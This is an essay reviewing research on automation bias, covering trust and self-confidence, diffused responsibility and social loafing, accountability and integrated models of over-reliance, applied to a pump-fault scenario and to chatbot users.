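Whether a person should follow a recommendation depends on how good the aid is relative to them, and several researchers have found that the difference between trust in the aid and self-confidence predicts reliance better than trust alone. Zhang and colleagues cite work by De Vries and others in which this difference strongly predicted whether people gave control to the automation. They also cite driving research by Kantowitz and others in which people tended to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, especially in familiar places.

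Patton ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. In a simulated warehouse, people with more trust in the automation and less self-confidence used it more. Making the task harder did not change use, possibly because it did not lower their self-confidence. When people had to identify hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. The last experiment indicated that use depended on how demanding people found the task and on changes in the gap between their trust and self-confidence.

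People's confidence in their own ability can differ from their skill. Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley that found no correlation between how accurate people were by themselves and how much they used automation. People who overrate themselves will reject good advice, and people who underrate themselves will accept bad advice from an aid they don't think much of. Underrating themselves could help explain why some people rely on automation without trusting it highly, including the mammogram readers who seemed to follow a tool they mistrusted when a cancer was hard to see.

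### Fluent answers from language models

Trust seems to matter more for chatbots than the reviews of older automation would suggest. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust in AI strongly predicted who followed wrong answers, whereas an average correlation of .15 would suggest a weak link. Shaw and Nave counted only wrong answers, so their measure excluded cases where people agreed with good advice they didn't need. Their participants could also choose whether to open the chatbot. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's suggestion that trust and reliance are more closely related when people have this choice and can judge how much the automation is helping. Participants had the choice but, without feedback on the puzzles, probably couldn't judge how much the chatbot was helping.

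A language model also gives people a new reason to trust it, because it writes well. The machine heuristic does not easily explain this trust, since it depends on signs that the source is a machine, and confident, articulate prose is a sign of an educated person. If good writing makes a chatbot's answers more convincing, people may be applying a different rule that usually works when they judge each other, which is that someone who explains a thing clearly probably understands it. The two rules could also work together, with readers crediting a chatbot with both a computer's accuracy and an expert's understanding.

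In a study published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers and explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. They seem to have taken length as a sign of quality, much as people did with the "specialist" label on the television set.

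In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of professionals and others working with AI. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not improve their decisions. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, and less experienced professionals who know little about AI are especially susceptible. Romeo and Conti treat excessive trust as only one cause of automation bias, along with factors such as expertise and how hard the advice is to verify. An explanation can affect both trust and how easy the advice is to verify, since it may give users something to check or another reason to feel that checking is unnecessary.

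Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations to better reflect how confident the model was in each answer. People then became better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were no more accurate than before, so the improvement must have come from the wording.

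## Handing responsibility to the system

A person who doubts an aid may still follow it if they feel that a mistake would not really be theirs. Diffusion of responsibility, with the aid as the agent that shares the task, would lead to errors in four steps:

1. The person sees the aid as a teammate, not just as an instrument.
2. They therefore feel less responsible for the outcome.
3. Because they feel less responsible, they put less effort into looking at the raw data and thinking about it.
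4. When the aid is wrong, they miss the problem or follow the bad advice.

Someone can also skip a check to save effort while feeling as responsible as ever, so errors alone don't show that a reduced sense of responsibility contributed to them. The correlation in Skitka's simulator study between errors and a sense of having off-loaded responsibility doesn't show this either.

### Bystanders and social loafing

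The idea of diffused responsibility comes from research on emergencies. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with what they thought were other students, one of whom seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Darley and Latané suggested that each listener felt only a share of the responsibility and could assume somebody else had already called for help.

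In a related effect called social loafing, people put less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. They pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski that found the same in mental work. People in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone, and they made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task much like watching gauges.

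Karau and Williams (1993) combined the results of many such experiments and found that people loafed more when nobody could evaluate their individual contributions, when the task mattered little to them, when they expected their partner to do well, and when their own work duplicated their partner's. A good automated aid usually meets the last two conditions, since it looks for the same problems as the person and rarely misses one.

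But the effort account can explain those two conditions without responsibility. If my partner is nearly always right and I am repeating their work, my effort adds little, so by that account's cost-benefit rule I should save it. Whether anyone will evaluate me, however, doesn't change how much a check would add. Experiments that change who has to answer for a result therefore test the responsibility account better than experiments that change how good the partner is.

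### Two people checking one system

If people loaf when they share a task with a machine, they should also loaf when they share it with another person. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Cymek (2018) tested this in a simulated chemical plant, where people could cross-check an automated system's decisions and the researchers recorded each check. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews this work. People checked less when a partner had the same job than when they worked alone. In one of the two experiments, apparently Cymek's, partners checked so little that the number of decisions checked by at least one of them was not reliably higher than the number checked by a person working alone.

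A second inspector should help a great deal if both work as hard as they would alone. If each independently catches 70% of defects, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) would get past both, so together they would catch 91%.

Skitka looked for this benefit in the flight simulator. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In a pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons, and the experimenters made both students responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again left six events unannounced and gave six wrong directives. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the directives, with no reliable difference between pairs and students flying alone on either measure.

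Loafing could account for this, but it would have to be severe. If each member of a pair had independently missed 1.85 of the six events (31%), both would have missed the same event only about 9.5% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. For a pair to miss 31%, each member would have to miss about 56%.

There are simpler explanations than loafing. The co-pilots may have been busy with their sums. The two students' errors were also probably not independent, because they shared a screen and an aid, and whatever led one to believe a wrong message could have misled the other. If so, a second person would add little even if neither had loafed.

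Loafing theory also doesn't predict any particular result for a crew. Two people who each work a little less than they would alone may still catch more errors than one person. Skitka also mentions social facilitation, the finding that the presence of others strengthens a person's readiest response. She expected this to improve performance if the readiest response was to watch the instruments. But students in her first experiment followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives, so their readiest response may have been to obey the aid, in which case company would make performance worse. To detect loafing, she would have needed to record how often each student looked at the gauges.

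#### Seeing the partner's results

Later experiments separated knowing that someone shares a task from seeing what they concluded. Cymek describes two experiments she published with Dietrich Manzey in 2022, in which two people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other while also doing other tasks. In one experiment, the second person could see the ratings of a highly reliable first person and checked much less than people working alone. The second person did not put the saved effort into the parallel task that was theirs alone. The attention account, which holds that people skip checks to look after something else, does not easily explain this result, which looks more like a loss of motivation.

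In the other experiment, the second person could not see the first person's ratings, and neither partner loafed. Cymek's 2024 paper reports the same contrast for a task that resembled reading mammograms, with no other task to do at the same time. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched images alone and 40 worked in teams of two. There was no sign of loafing when the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than the first, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

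These results are a problem for the second step of the chain. In the experiments without shared results, people knew that someone else was doing the same job, so they could share the blame, but they still worked as hard as people on their own. People cut their effort when they could see work that was already done, and often done well, which also makes a further check less worthwhile. An aid's output is always visible in this way, so people might loaf when they use an aid, but the effort account predicts the same thing without involving responsibility.

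### Sharing an inspection with a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when working with a machine as they do when working with a person. Students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 blurred images of circuit boards. They moved a small square with the mouse to bring one part of the image into focus at a time, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long.

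Twenty-two students inspected boards alone while an industrial robot arm appeared to inspect a different set. Another 20 received boards that the robot appeared to have inspected first, with marks around the defects. The robot's inspections were simulated. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot left five defects unmarked.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working with the robot found 3.3. This is roughly what loafing predicts, but the measures of effort and responsibility do not fit:

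| Step | What the researchers measured | Students with the robot, compared with students alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt responsibility | Agreement with "I felt responsible for the task" | No reliable difference; both groups agreed |
| Effort | Share of each board uncovered | No reliable difference; about 90% in both groups |
| Effort | Time spent on each board | No reliable difference; from about 19 seconds down to 11 in both groups |
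| Effort | The students' own ratings | No reliable difference; both groups said they had tried hard |
| Errors | Defects found among the five the robot missed | About one fewer |

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept up the routine of moving the mouse but thought less about what they saw. Such inattentive processing would not show up in the area or time measures, so they propose recording brain activity in future studies to detect it.

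The students with the robot may also have missed defects for reasons unrelated to teamwork. They had seen the robot correctly mark 72 defects in a row, so they had good reason to think an unmarked scratch was harmless. The students working alone never saw marks. A fairer comparison would show both groups the same marks, telling one group they came from a teammate and the other that they came from software.

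The evidence for the difference itself is also modest. The statistics that Cymek and colleagues report imply a one-sided test, and with a two-sided test the result would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance. They also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on working with robots and the other on visual inspection, so the students who signed up for each may have differed from the start.

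An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis found the opposite pattern. People filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They filled as many bags with a partner as alone and made no more mistakes, but they tended to say that they had tried least hard with the robot. The later experiment found worse results without any reported drop in effort, so neither found the combination of lower effort and worse results that the account predicts.

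### Feeling less in control

The second step has better experimental support, at least for feelings closely related to responsibility. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied the sense of agency, which is the feeling that one is controlling one's actions and their effects. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated aircraft, and whenever another aircraft appeared on their flight path, someone or something had to change course. The researchers varied how much of this the autopilot did:

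| Level | Chooses the new heading | Sets it | Engages it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| 3 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| 4 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After each block of nine trials, the participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings fell with each increase in automation. The researchers also used a less direct measure, intentional binding, which is people's tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than an involuntary movement and the same effect. Participants estimated the delay between engaging the new heading and learning whether it had worked. Their estimates grew longer as the autopilot did more, except at the shortest delay, which suggests a weaker sense of agency.

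The difference between levels 1 and 2 is the most relevant to automation bias, because level 2 resembles following an aid's recommendation by hand. At level 2, participants still dialled in the heading and pressed the button, but they felt less like the cause of what happened than at level 1.

However, Berberian and colleagues did not test whether people who felt less in control also checked less or made more mistakes, and the display gave participants no wrong advice to catch. Participants were also right to feel less in control, because they were doing less.

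#### A formula for responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compare how responsible people feel with their measured causal responsibility, meaning their share in producing the outcome. Causal responsibility is separate from legal or moral responsibility. For example, a doctor who signs whatever a program recommends is legally responsible for the prescription but contributes nothing to the choice.

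If X is the person's action and Y is the aid's output, the measure is

responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. H(X) is the unpredictability of the person's action when we know nothing else, and H(X | Y) is what remains once we know what the aid advised. Responsibility is 0 for someone who always follows the aid, because we can predict their actions exactly from its advice, and 1 for someone whose actions are unrelated to its advice. Suppose a person accepts half of all items and rejects the other half. Their responsibility is 0.47 if they go against the aid one time in ten, whichever way it advises, and 0.08 if they do so one time in a hundred.

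The measure reflects how much the aid influences a person's decisions, not how carefully the person checks it. Someone who checks every item thoroughly and always finds the aid to be right scores 0, while someone who ignores the aid and tosses a coin scores 1.

Douer and Meyer tested 60 engineering students in pairs. One student in each pair judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, while the other watched. The task was hard to do well without help. The judging students used two aids for 100 items each, one about as good as they were and one much better. An ideal user of the better aid would have a responsibility of 12% and would go against the aid on only about two items in 100, even though the aid would be wrong on about 13. With the weaker aid, the ideal user would have a responsibility of 69% and would go against it on about 18 items in 100.

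The students' behaviour fitted these predictions. Both the students doing the task and those watching rated human responsibility lower when the aid was better. People therefore feel less responsible when they work with a good aid, and this drop is largely accurate. The students doing the task were less accurate about bad outcomes, which they tended to blame on the aid more than on their own limits. The observers did not take enough account of the aid when they judged the other student's responsibility.

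This suggests a different order of events from the one in the chain. People may first rely on an aid because it performs better than they do, and then correctly notice that they are contributing little. In that case, they feel less responsible because they rely on the aid, and changing how responsible they feel would not change how much they check.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, also found an exception to the account. When people who were poor at a task had a much better aid, they took on more responsibility than they should have and interfered with good advice. If people naturally handed responsibility to machines, this group should have handed over the most.

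It is also unclear whether people treat a machine differently from a person when they share a decision. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people play a game in which two decision makers jointly chose how to divide money with somebody else. Participants reported about the same responsibility and guilt whether their partner was a human or a machine. This is compatible with the first step of the chain, in which a machine can stand in for a teammate. But the game involved a choice about fairness and did not test whether people overlook problems such as a failed engine.

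### Having to answer for the result

These experiments changed the partner or the automation and then measured how people felt. Testing whether responsibility affects checking requires changing the responsibility while keeping the aid the same. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) did this with 181 participants in *Accountability and automation bias*. Some participants were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for other parts of the work, and some for nothing. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for other parts of the work did not reduce errors.

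This is the best evidence that responsibility influences automation bias, because everyone used the same aid and only their accountability differed. The usual explanation is that people who expect to have to justify a decision examine the evidence more carefully before making it.

Parasuraman and Manzey object that the instructions may have worked by giving people specific goals. Telling people that they will answer for accuracy also tells them that accuracy is what counts, so they may shift some attention from the joystick to the gauges without feeling any more responsible. The pattern of results fits this objection well. If accountability made people more conscientious in general, it should have brought some benefit whichever part of the work they had to answer for.

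The results do not rule out the responsibility account either, since a person who must answer for only one part of a job has reason to neglect the rest. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling two groups that accuracy is the priority, and telling only the second that they will have to justify their decisions. If the second group checked more, accountability would have an effect beyond that of the stated priority.

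#### Telling people that they are responsible

Organisations often take the weaker step of reminding people that the decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this in hiring. Participants viewed an AI-based system's assessment of job applicants on a dashboard and chose whom to take forward. One group received general information about the system, another also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision.

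The researchers expected people to check more if they were told about possible errors or told that they were responsible, but only the information about errors had this effect. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

Skitka's crew study had found something similar. She varied the training as well as the size of the crew. Students taught only that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those taught that they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. A third group was also told to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them. They followed 2.59, reliably fewer than either of the other groups, but missed as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen made no difference.

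In both studies, teaching people how things go wrong had more effect than telling them about their duty, which did little. The simplest explanation is that learning about errors gives people a reason to check, because they come to think that the aid is more likely to be wrong or that they could be misled more easily. Being told they are responsible gives them no such reason. It also isn't the same as being held accountable, since a participant who is told "this is your decision" may not expect anybody to ask about it afterwards. These null results are therefore stronger evidence against the usefulness of reminders than against responsibility as a cause of over-reliance.

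### Explanations that shift responsibility to the AI

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to trace several steps of the chain in one experiment. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI advised them, and the researchers had altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. For 102 participants, the AI also showed which features of the car had influenced its estimate. On average, participants abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI about once each.

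Some researchers argue that an explanation makes an AI look like an agent with its own reasons, and so like something that can carry responsibility. In their statistical model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent, people who found it more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome, and those who held it more responsible switched to its wrong answers more often. This effect through responsibility was about as strong as a separate effect through trust in the AI's competence. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed fewer of its wrong answers.

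The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so only the first link in this model is experimental. The other links are correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of only .10 with holding the AI responsible and .11 with adopting its wrong answers. With 200 people, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations cause people to hand over responsibility or make more errors.

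The stronger correlation, .32, is between holding the AI responsible and adopting its wrong answers. But participants answered the questions after the task, so, as in Skitka's simulator study, they may have been describing what they had done.

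## Where the explanations predict different results

Every proposed cause of automation bias predicts that people will sometimes follow wrong advice, so counting errors cannot show which cause produced them. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots complied. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Several causes would each produce a gap like this one. The pilots with the automated checklist may have wanted to avoid the effort of reading the instruments, or they may have been too busy to look. They may have used the checklist's answer in place of the evidence, thought that the system knew better, or felt that a mistake would be the system's fault.

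*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also notes that over-reliance may come from too much trust, error or a wish to avoid responsibility. Skitka offers another explanation, which has little to do with automation. The aid in her simulator always recommended doing something, whereas the instruments that contradicted it generally implied doing nothing, or something else. Students who prefer acting to waiting would therefore make commission errors whatever the source of the advice.

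An experimenter can separate the causes only by changing something that should affect over-reliance under one account but not under another. This is difficult because several causes can act together, and the best-known models of automation bias combine them.

### Three processes in one framework

Mosier and Skitka suggested in 1996 that people over-rely on automation because they save mental effort, treat the computer as an expert, or share responsibility with it. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues combined these ideas into a single account for the US Army and matched them with the cognitive, social and motivational processes that psychologists use to explain why groups often achieve less than their members could.

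The cognitive process begins when the aid gives its answer before the person has decided. In the extreme case, the person adopts the answer immediately (substitution). In milder cases, the person gives it too much weight (anchoring), so the framework treats the two as degrees of the same process. Because this process can only push people towards the aid, it cannot explain why people often ignore good aids.

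In the social process, people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. Both estimates can be wrong. Students about to search 200 slides for a camouflaged soldier expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors and a previous participant about 46. But people also tend to overrate their own ability. Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that some people also rely on themselves because they like to feel in control, or because they think they should rely on themselves.

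The motivational process determines how hard the person works. People try harder when they think their effort is needed, when good performance is likely to be rewarded, and when the reward is worth the trouble. A very reliable aid makes their effort seem unnecessary, while tiredness, boredom and other tasks make the work seem more burdensome.

The framework is broad, but its categories do not match the mechanisms one would want to test. It classifies saving effort as both a cognitive shortcut and low motivation. It also treats competing tasks as a burden that lowers motivation, whereas in the attention account they draw people's eyes elsewhere even when people are working hard.

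Evidence also goes against two of the framework's other predictions. It predicts that tired people will rely on automation more, but the exhausted students in the Berlin life-support simulation checked the automation more. It also suggests that over-reliance might not exist in combat, where mistakes can be lethal, and cites interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. Two years after the framework was published, Patriot crews in Iraq acted on their system's classification and fired on friendly aircraft, although they probably had very little time to do anything else.

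To test one process, Dzindolet and colleagues advise holding the other two constant. In some experiments, they showed students the aid's answers only after the students had given their own, so nobody could use the aid's answers as a shortcut. The students then chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's, and both choices took the same effort. Most chose their own answers, even when they knew the aid had done far better. In another experiment, where the aid's answers came first, students were more likely to err when the aid was wrong than when it was right. The researchers conclude that the shortcut outweighed a tendency to underuse the aid. But the comparison is loose, because the earlier experiments measured choices about rewards, while this one measured errors on the slides.

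### Learned carelessness and its correction

Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model, which they set out in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives attention the central role. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator's attitudes, the demands of the situation and the properties of the system determine how inclined the operator is to leave the aid unchecked. Competing tasks and a consistently reliable aid both increase this inclination.
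2. The operator's attention shifts away from the raw data, either as a deliberate strategy or without the operator noticing.
3. The operator looks at less of the raw data, or looks at it without taking in what it says.
4. If the aid is right, nothing goes wrong. If the aid is wrong, the operator makes an omission or commission error.

If an operator checks an automated aid less and nothing goes wrong, the operator is inclined to check even less next time. This loop is called learned carelessness. If the aid fails and the operator notices the consequences, the operator trusts it less and checks more.

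Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a formula that behaves like these two loops. It describes people who use an AI assistant to judge whether evidence supports a claim:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + answers that proved right) ÷ (κ + answers seen)

In Trattner's model, people check less as perceived reliability rises and as checking takes more effort, and check more when they are confident in their own judgement. If someone hears that an assistant is 90% reliable and gives that statement the weight of 20 answers (κ = 20), perceived reliability after 50 correct answers is 68 ÷ 70, or 97.1%. One wrong answer then lowers it to 95.8%, and it takes another 34 correct answers to bring it back to 97.1%. Trattner has simulated the model but has not yet tested it on people.

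In Trattner's setting, a correct explanation follows every claim and reveals every error. Operators at work may learn of an error only if they check. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and an operator assumes that every answer they don't check is right. The aid appears 90% reliable if they check everything, 95% if they check half of its answers, and 98% if they check one in five. Checking less makes the aid look better, which gives the operator a reason to check even less. The correcting loop then depends on failures that are hard to miss. Trattner cites an experiment by Bahner and others in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

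Hidden failures may also explain a result from the 1993 monitoring experiments. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, two versions of the automation had constant reliability, one right 87.5% of the time and the other only 56.25%. People using the worse version should have become more watchful after so many failures, but the researchers found no effect of reliability. The model can explain this if people never became aware of most of the failures they missed, since those failures would not have made them more watchful.

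Parasuraman and Manzey's model does not cover discounting. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey noted that few studies showed whether commission errors come from giving the aid's information too much weight or from neglecting evidence that people have looked at. The model explains errors caused by neglect much better than errors caused by giving the aid too much weight.

The model also assumes that an operator who pays attention can recognise a mistake, but some users lack the knowledge to do so. Paying more attention will not help them, and they will not notice the failures that are supposed to make them more careful. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which the share of participants using AI daily rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. The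 problem may therefore be growing, but the survey measured confidence rather than ability, and participants may just have become more realistic about how hard checking is.

Whether people who cannot evaluate the advice themselves show automation bias depends on the definition. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence as accessible only if the person could recognise it as contradictory with enough effort and the expertise their role requires. On this definition, a patient who cannot read a heart trace is not biased for accepting a program's interpretation of it, but a cardiologist who accepts the interpretation without looking at the trace may be.

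### A shortcut or too much trust

Jovchevski and colleagues divide the explanations into two groups. In the cognitive-heuristic account, automation bias is a by-product of people's tendency to save mental effort. They use the aid's output as a shortcut and don't examine the contrary evidence. In the overtrust account, people trust the aid more than its abilities warrant.

The overtrust and heuristic accounts are partly compatible. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey for the overtrust account because Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to overtrust. But in Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model, overtrust leads people to look at less of the raw data, which is the behaviour the heuristic account describes, so trust could be the reason people take the shortcut. The accounts make clearly different predictions only once a person has taken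 in the contrary evidence. Someone who was merely saving effort should then reject the advice, while someone who overtrusts the aid may not.

One objection to the overtrust account is that people who follow an aid against their own judgment may have good reason to doubt that judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's actual abilities, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent such applicants, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate.

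The example is convincing because the officer ignores a known reason to doubt the system in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues' more general test is whether reliance leads to correct or incorrect decisions. That test is less convincing because even ideal use of an aid leads to some wrong decisions.

### Predictions for a misdiagnosed pump fault

Suppose an operator supervises a plant in which water passes through a filter to a pump. The flow drops, and an aid reports that the pump has failed and recommends switching to the standby pump. In fact the filter is clogged, and the standby pump draws water through the same filter, so switching won't help. Two raw pressure readings, one from each side of the filter, would reveal the mistake because they differ much more than they should.

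The table gives the predicted effect of six changes on the share of operators who follow the wrong diagnosis. It uses the simplest version of each account and assumes that no other cause is at work. "Machine authority" means the belief that the machine judges better, as it did for Mosier and Skitka. An asterisk marks a fall that at least one other account also predicts, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

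| Account | Cheaper checks | Readings beside the message | Human label on the advice | Advice after a first judgement | No competing tasks | Operator must justify the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort saving | Fall* | Fall* | Same | Fall* | Small fall* | Fall* |
| Attention | Fall* | Fall* | Same | Fall* | Large fall* | Fall* |
| Substitution or anchoring | Same | Substitution: fall*; anchoring: same | Same | Fall* | Same | Small fall* |
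| Machine authority | Same | Same | Fall | Same | Same | Same, or a rise |
| Responsibility | Fall* | Fall* | Same | Same | Same | Fall* |

Checking takes less effort if, for example, the operator can open both readings with one click instead of searching through several screens. This should make no difference to operators who are sure the aid is right or who never think of checking. But it would help operators who are saving effort, are busy with other tasks, or feel too little responsibility to do much work. The maze experiments, in which a drawn path made an AI's mistakes easier to see, therefore support the effort account over only some of its rivals.

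Printing the readings beside the aid's message removes nearly all the effort of looking for them. If operators still switch pumps, they have either overruled the readings or failed to understand them. Skitka's written scenarios tested this. The format also distinguishes substitution, which depends on the message being easier to use than the evidence, from anchoring, which does not. The test works only if operators know that a large pressure difference means a clogged filter.

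Attributing the diagnosis to a human colleague is the most distinctive test, because only the authority account predicts that this change alone will reduce reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to use a human adviser's answers as a shortcut too. But the label may also change how accurate people expect the advice to be. If operators expect more errors from a colleague, the effort account also predicts more checking, because checking would be more worthwhile. Experimenters can give the same accuracy figure for both advisers, but this may remove part of the belief they want to study.

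A human label can also reduce reliance for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When Dzindolet's group asked students why they had based their reward on their own answers, 44% of those with a human aid gave moral reasons, such as fairness, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. In a trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, labelling advice as AI-generated increased reliance, as the authority account predicts.

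If operators read the pressures and record their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's, the aid can no longer save them that work, draw their attention away or influence their first answer. The three accounts based on these effects predict fewer errors. The authority account predicts little improvement because operators will abandon their diagnosis when the aid disagrees. The responsibility account also predicts little improvement because operators who know that the aid will share the task may give a careless first answer. A fall in errors, which Dzindolet's comparison seems to show, would count against these last two accounts but would not distinguish among the other three.

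Removing competing tasks is supposed to test the attention account, but the effort-saving account also predicts some improvement, because checking is less of a burden when it takes nothing away from other work. The accounts differ in how large the improvement should be. If divided attention is the whole problem, operators should catch almost every fault they have reason to expect, as people did in the 1993 experiment when monitoring was their only task. If effort is the problem, errors should persist wherever checking is laborious. Romeo and Conti describe automation bias as more closely linked to cognitive load than to multitasking itself, so an operator with one very demanding task may do no better than one with several easy tasks.

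Making operators justify their decisions is the weakest test for distinguishing the five accounts, because four of them predict that it will reduce errors. Operators who must justify themselves have more to lose from an error, a reason to pay attention to the pump, a reason to think again, and a stronger sense of responsibility for the outcome. The accountability experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick therefore shows that responsibility can matter, but not that a lack of it normally causes the errors.

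The effect of accountability also depends on which decisions people have to justify. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider tools for predicting reoffending particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced their personal and professional risks. Similarly, if a plant manager questions only the operators who override the aid, accountability should lead operators to follow more of its wrong diagnoses. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias, since the pressure comes from the institution, but it would look the same in an experiment.

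Effort saving and attention predict the same direction of change in all six columns, so these experiments can separate them only by the size of the effect. Recording how operators use the time they save would help. Skipping the readings to look after other equipment would support the attention account, while skipping them and doing nothing extra would support the effort account. Removing one cause can also expose another. For example, an operator who never opened the readings because it was too much trouble might still believe the aid after seeing them.

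### Questions to a chatbot

The pump operator has readings to neglect, but someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together may have only the chatbot's answer. The attention account then explains little, because the person has no other display to watch. Substitution does not really apply either, since a person with no evidence to consult cannot swap a question about the evidence for an easier one. Anchoring applies only if the person already has a view or looks for evidence afterwards.

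The effort account still applies if the evidence exists, for example in a leaflet or on a website. Checking now means finding a source, reading it and judging whether it is reliable, which takes far more effort than glancing at a gauge. The belief that the machine knows better probably matters most, because a person with nothing to compare the answer with can only go by their opinion of the source. Responsibility matters mainly when the person is working for someone else, such as an employee passing on a chatbot's summary, because people who ask on their own behalf bear the consequences themselves.

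Personal and moral advice is even less like the pump case because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, there may be no single correct answer. When there isn't one, researchers cannot count commission errors, though they can still measure whether the advice changes people's minds. The paper also cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

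Many uses of AI leave raw data to check. The reasoning puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments contained everything needed to solve them, so the results are a poor guide to how people behave when they have no way of checking. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software, produce files and commands that users could inspect. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee such agents, described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. People may also look only at surface signs, such as whether the agent has finished or whether the application runs. Participants checked less when they were short of time, when the stakes were low and when they were confident in the AI, as the effort account's cost-benefit rule would predict. Some said that when busy they might not realise how little they were checking, which fits the integrated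 model's view that people can neglect the raw data without noticing.

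## Whether people skip, miss or overrule contrary evidence

An operator who follows a wrong automated diagnosis may have skipped the raw data, looked at it without paying attention, or discounted it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by showing people the contrary evidence directly or by recording which pieces of evidence they open.

### Advice and gauges side by side

Skitka used written scenarios that presented the gauge readings as prominently as the computer's advice. If people still favoured the computer, they would be discounting the gauges. Otherwise, the students who followed wrong directives in her flight simulator had probably not checked the gauges.

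In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner when they heard a bang, smelled smoke and found the plane hard to handle. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student first had to show that they understood both recommendations. They then chose an engine in 18 versions of the problem, which stated how often the computer and the gauges were each right (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

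Another 69 students made similar choices about a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about the oil pressure, and 61 about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| Reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 52% |

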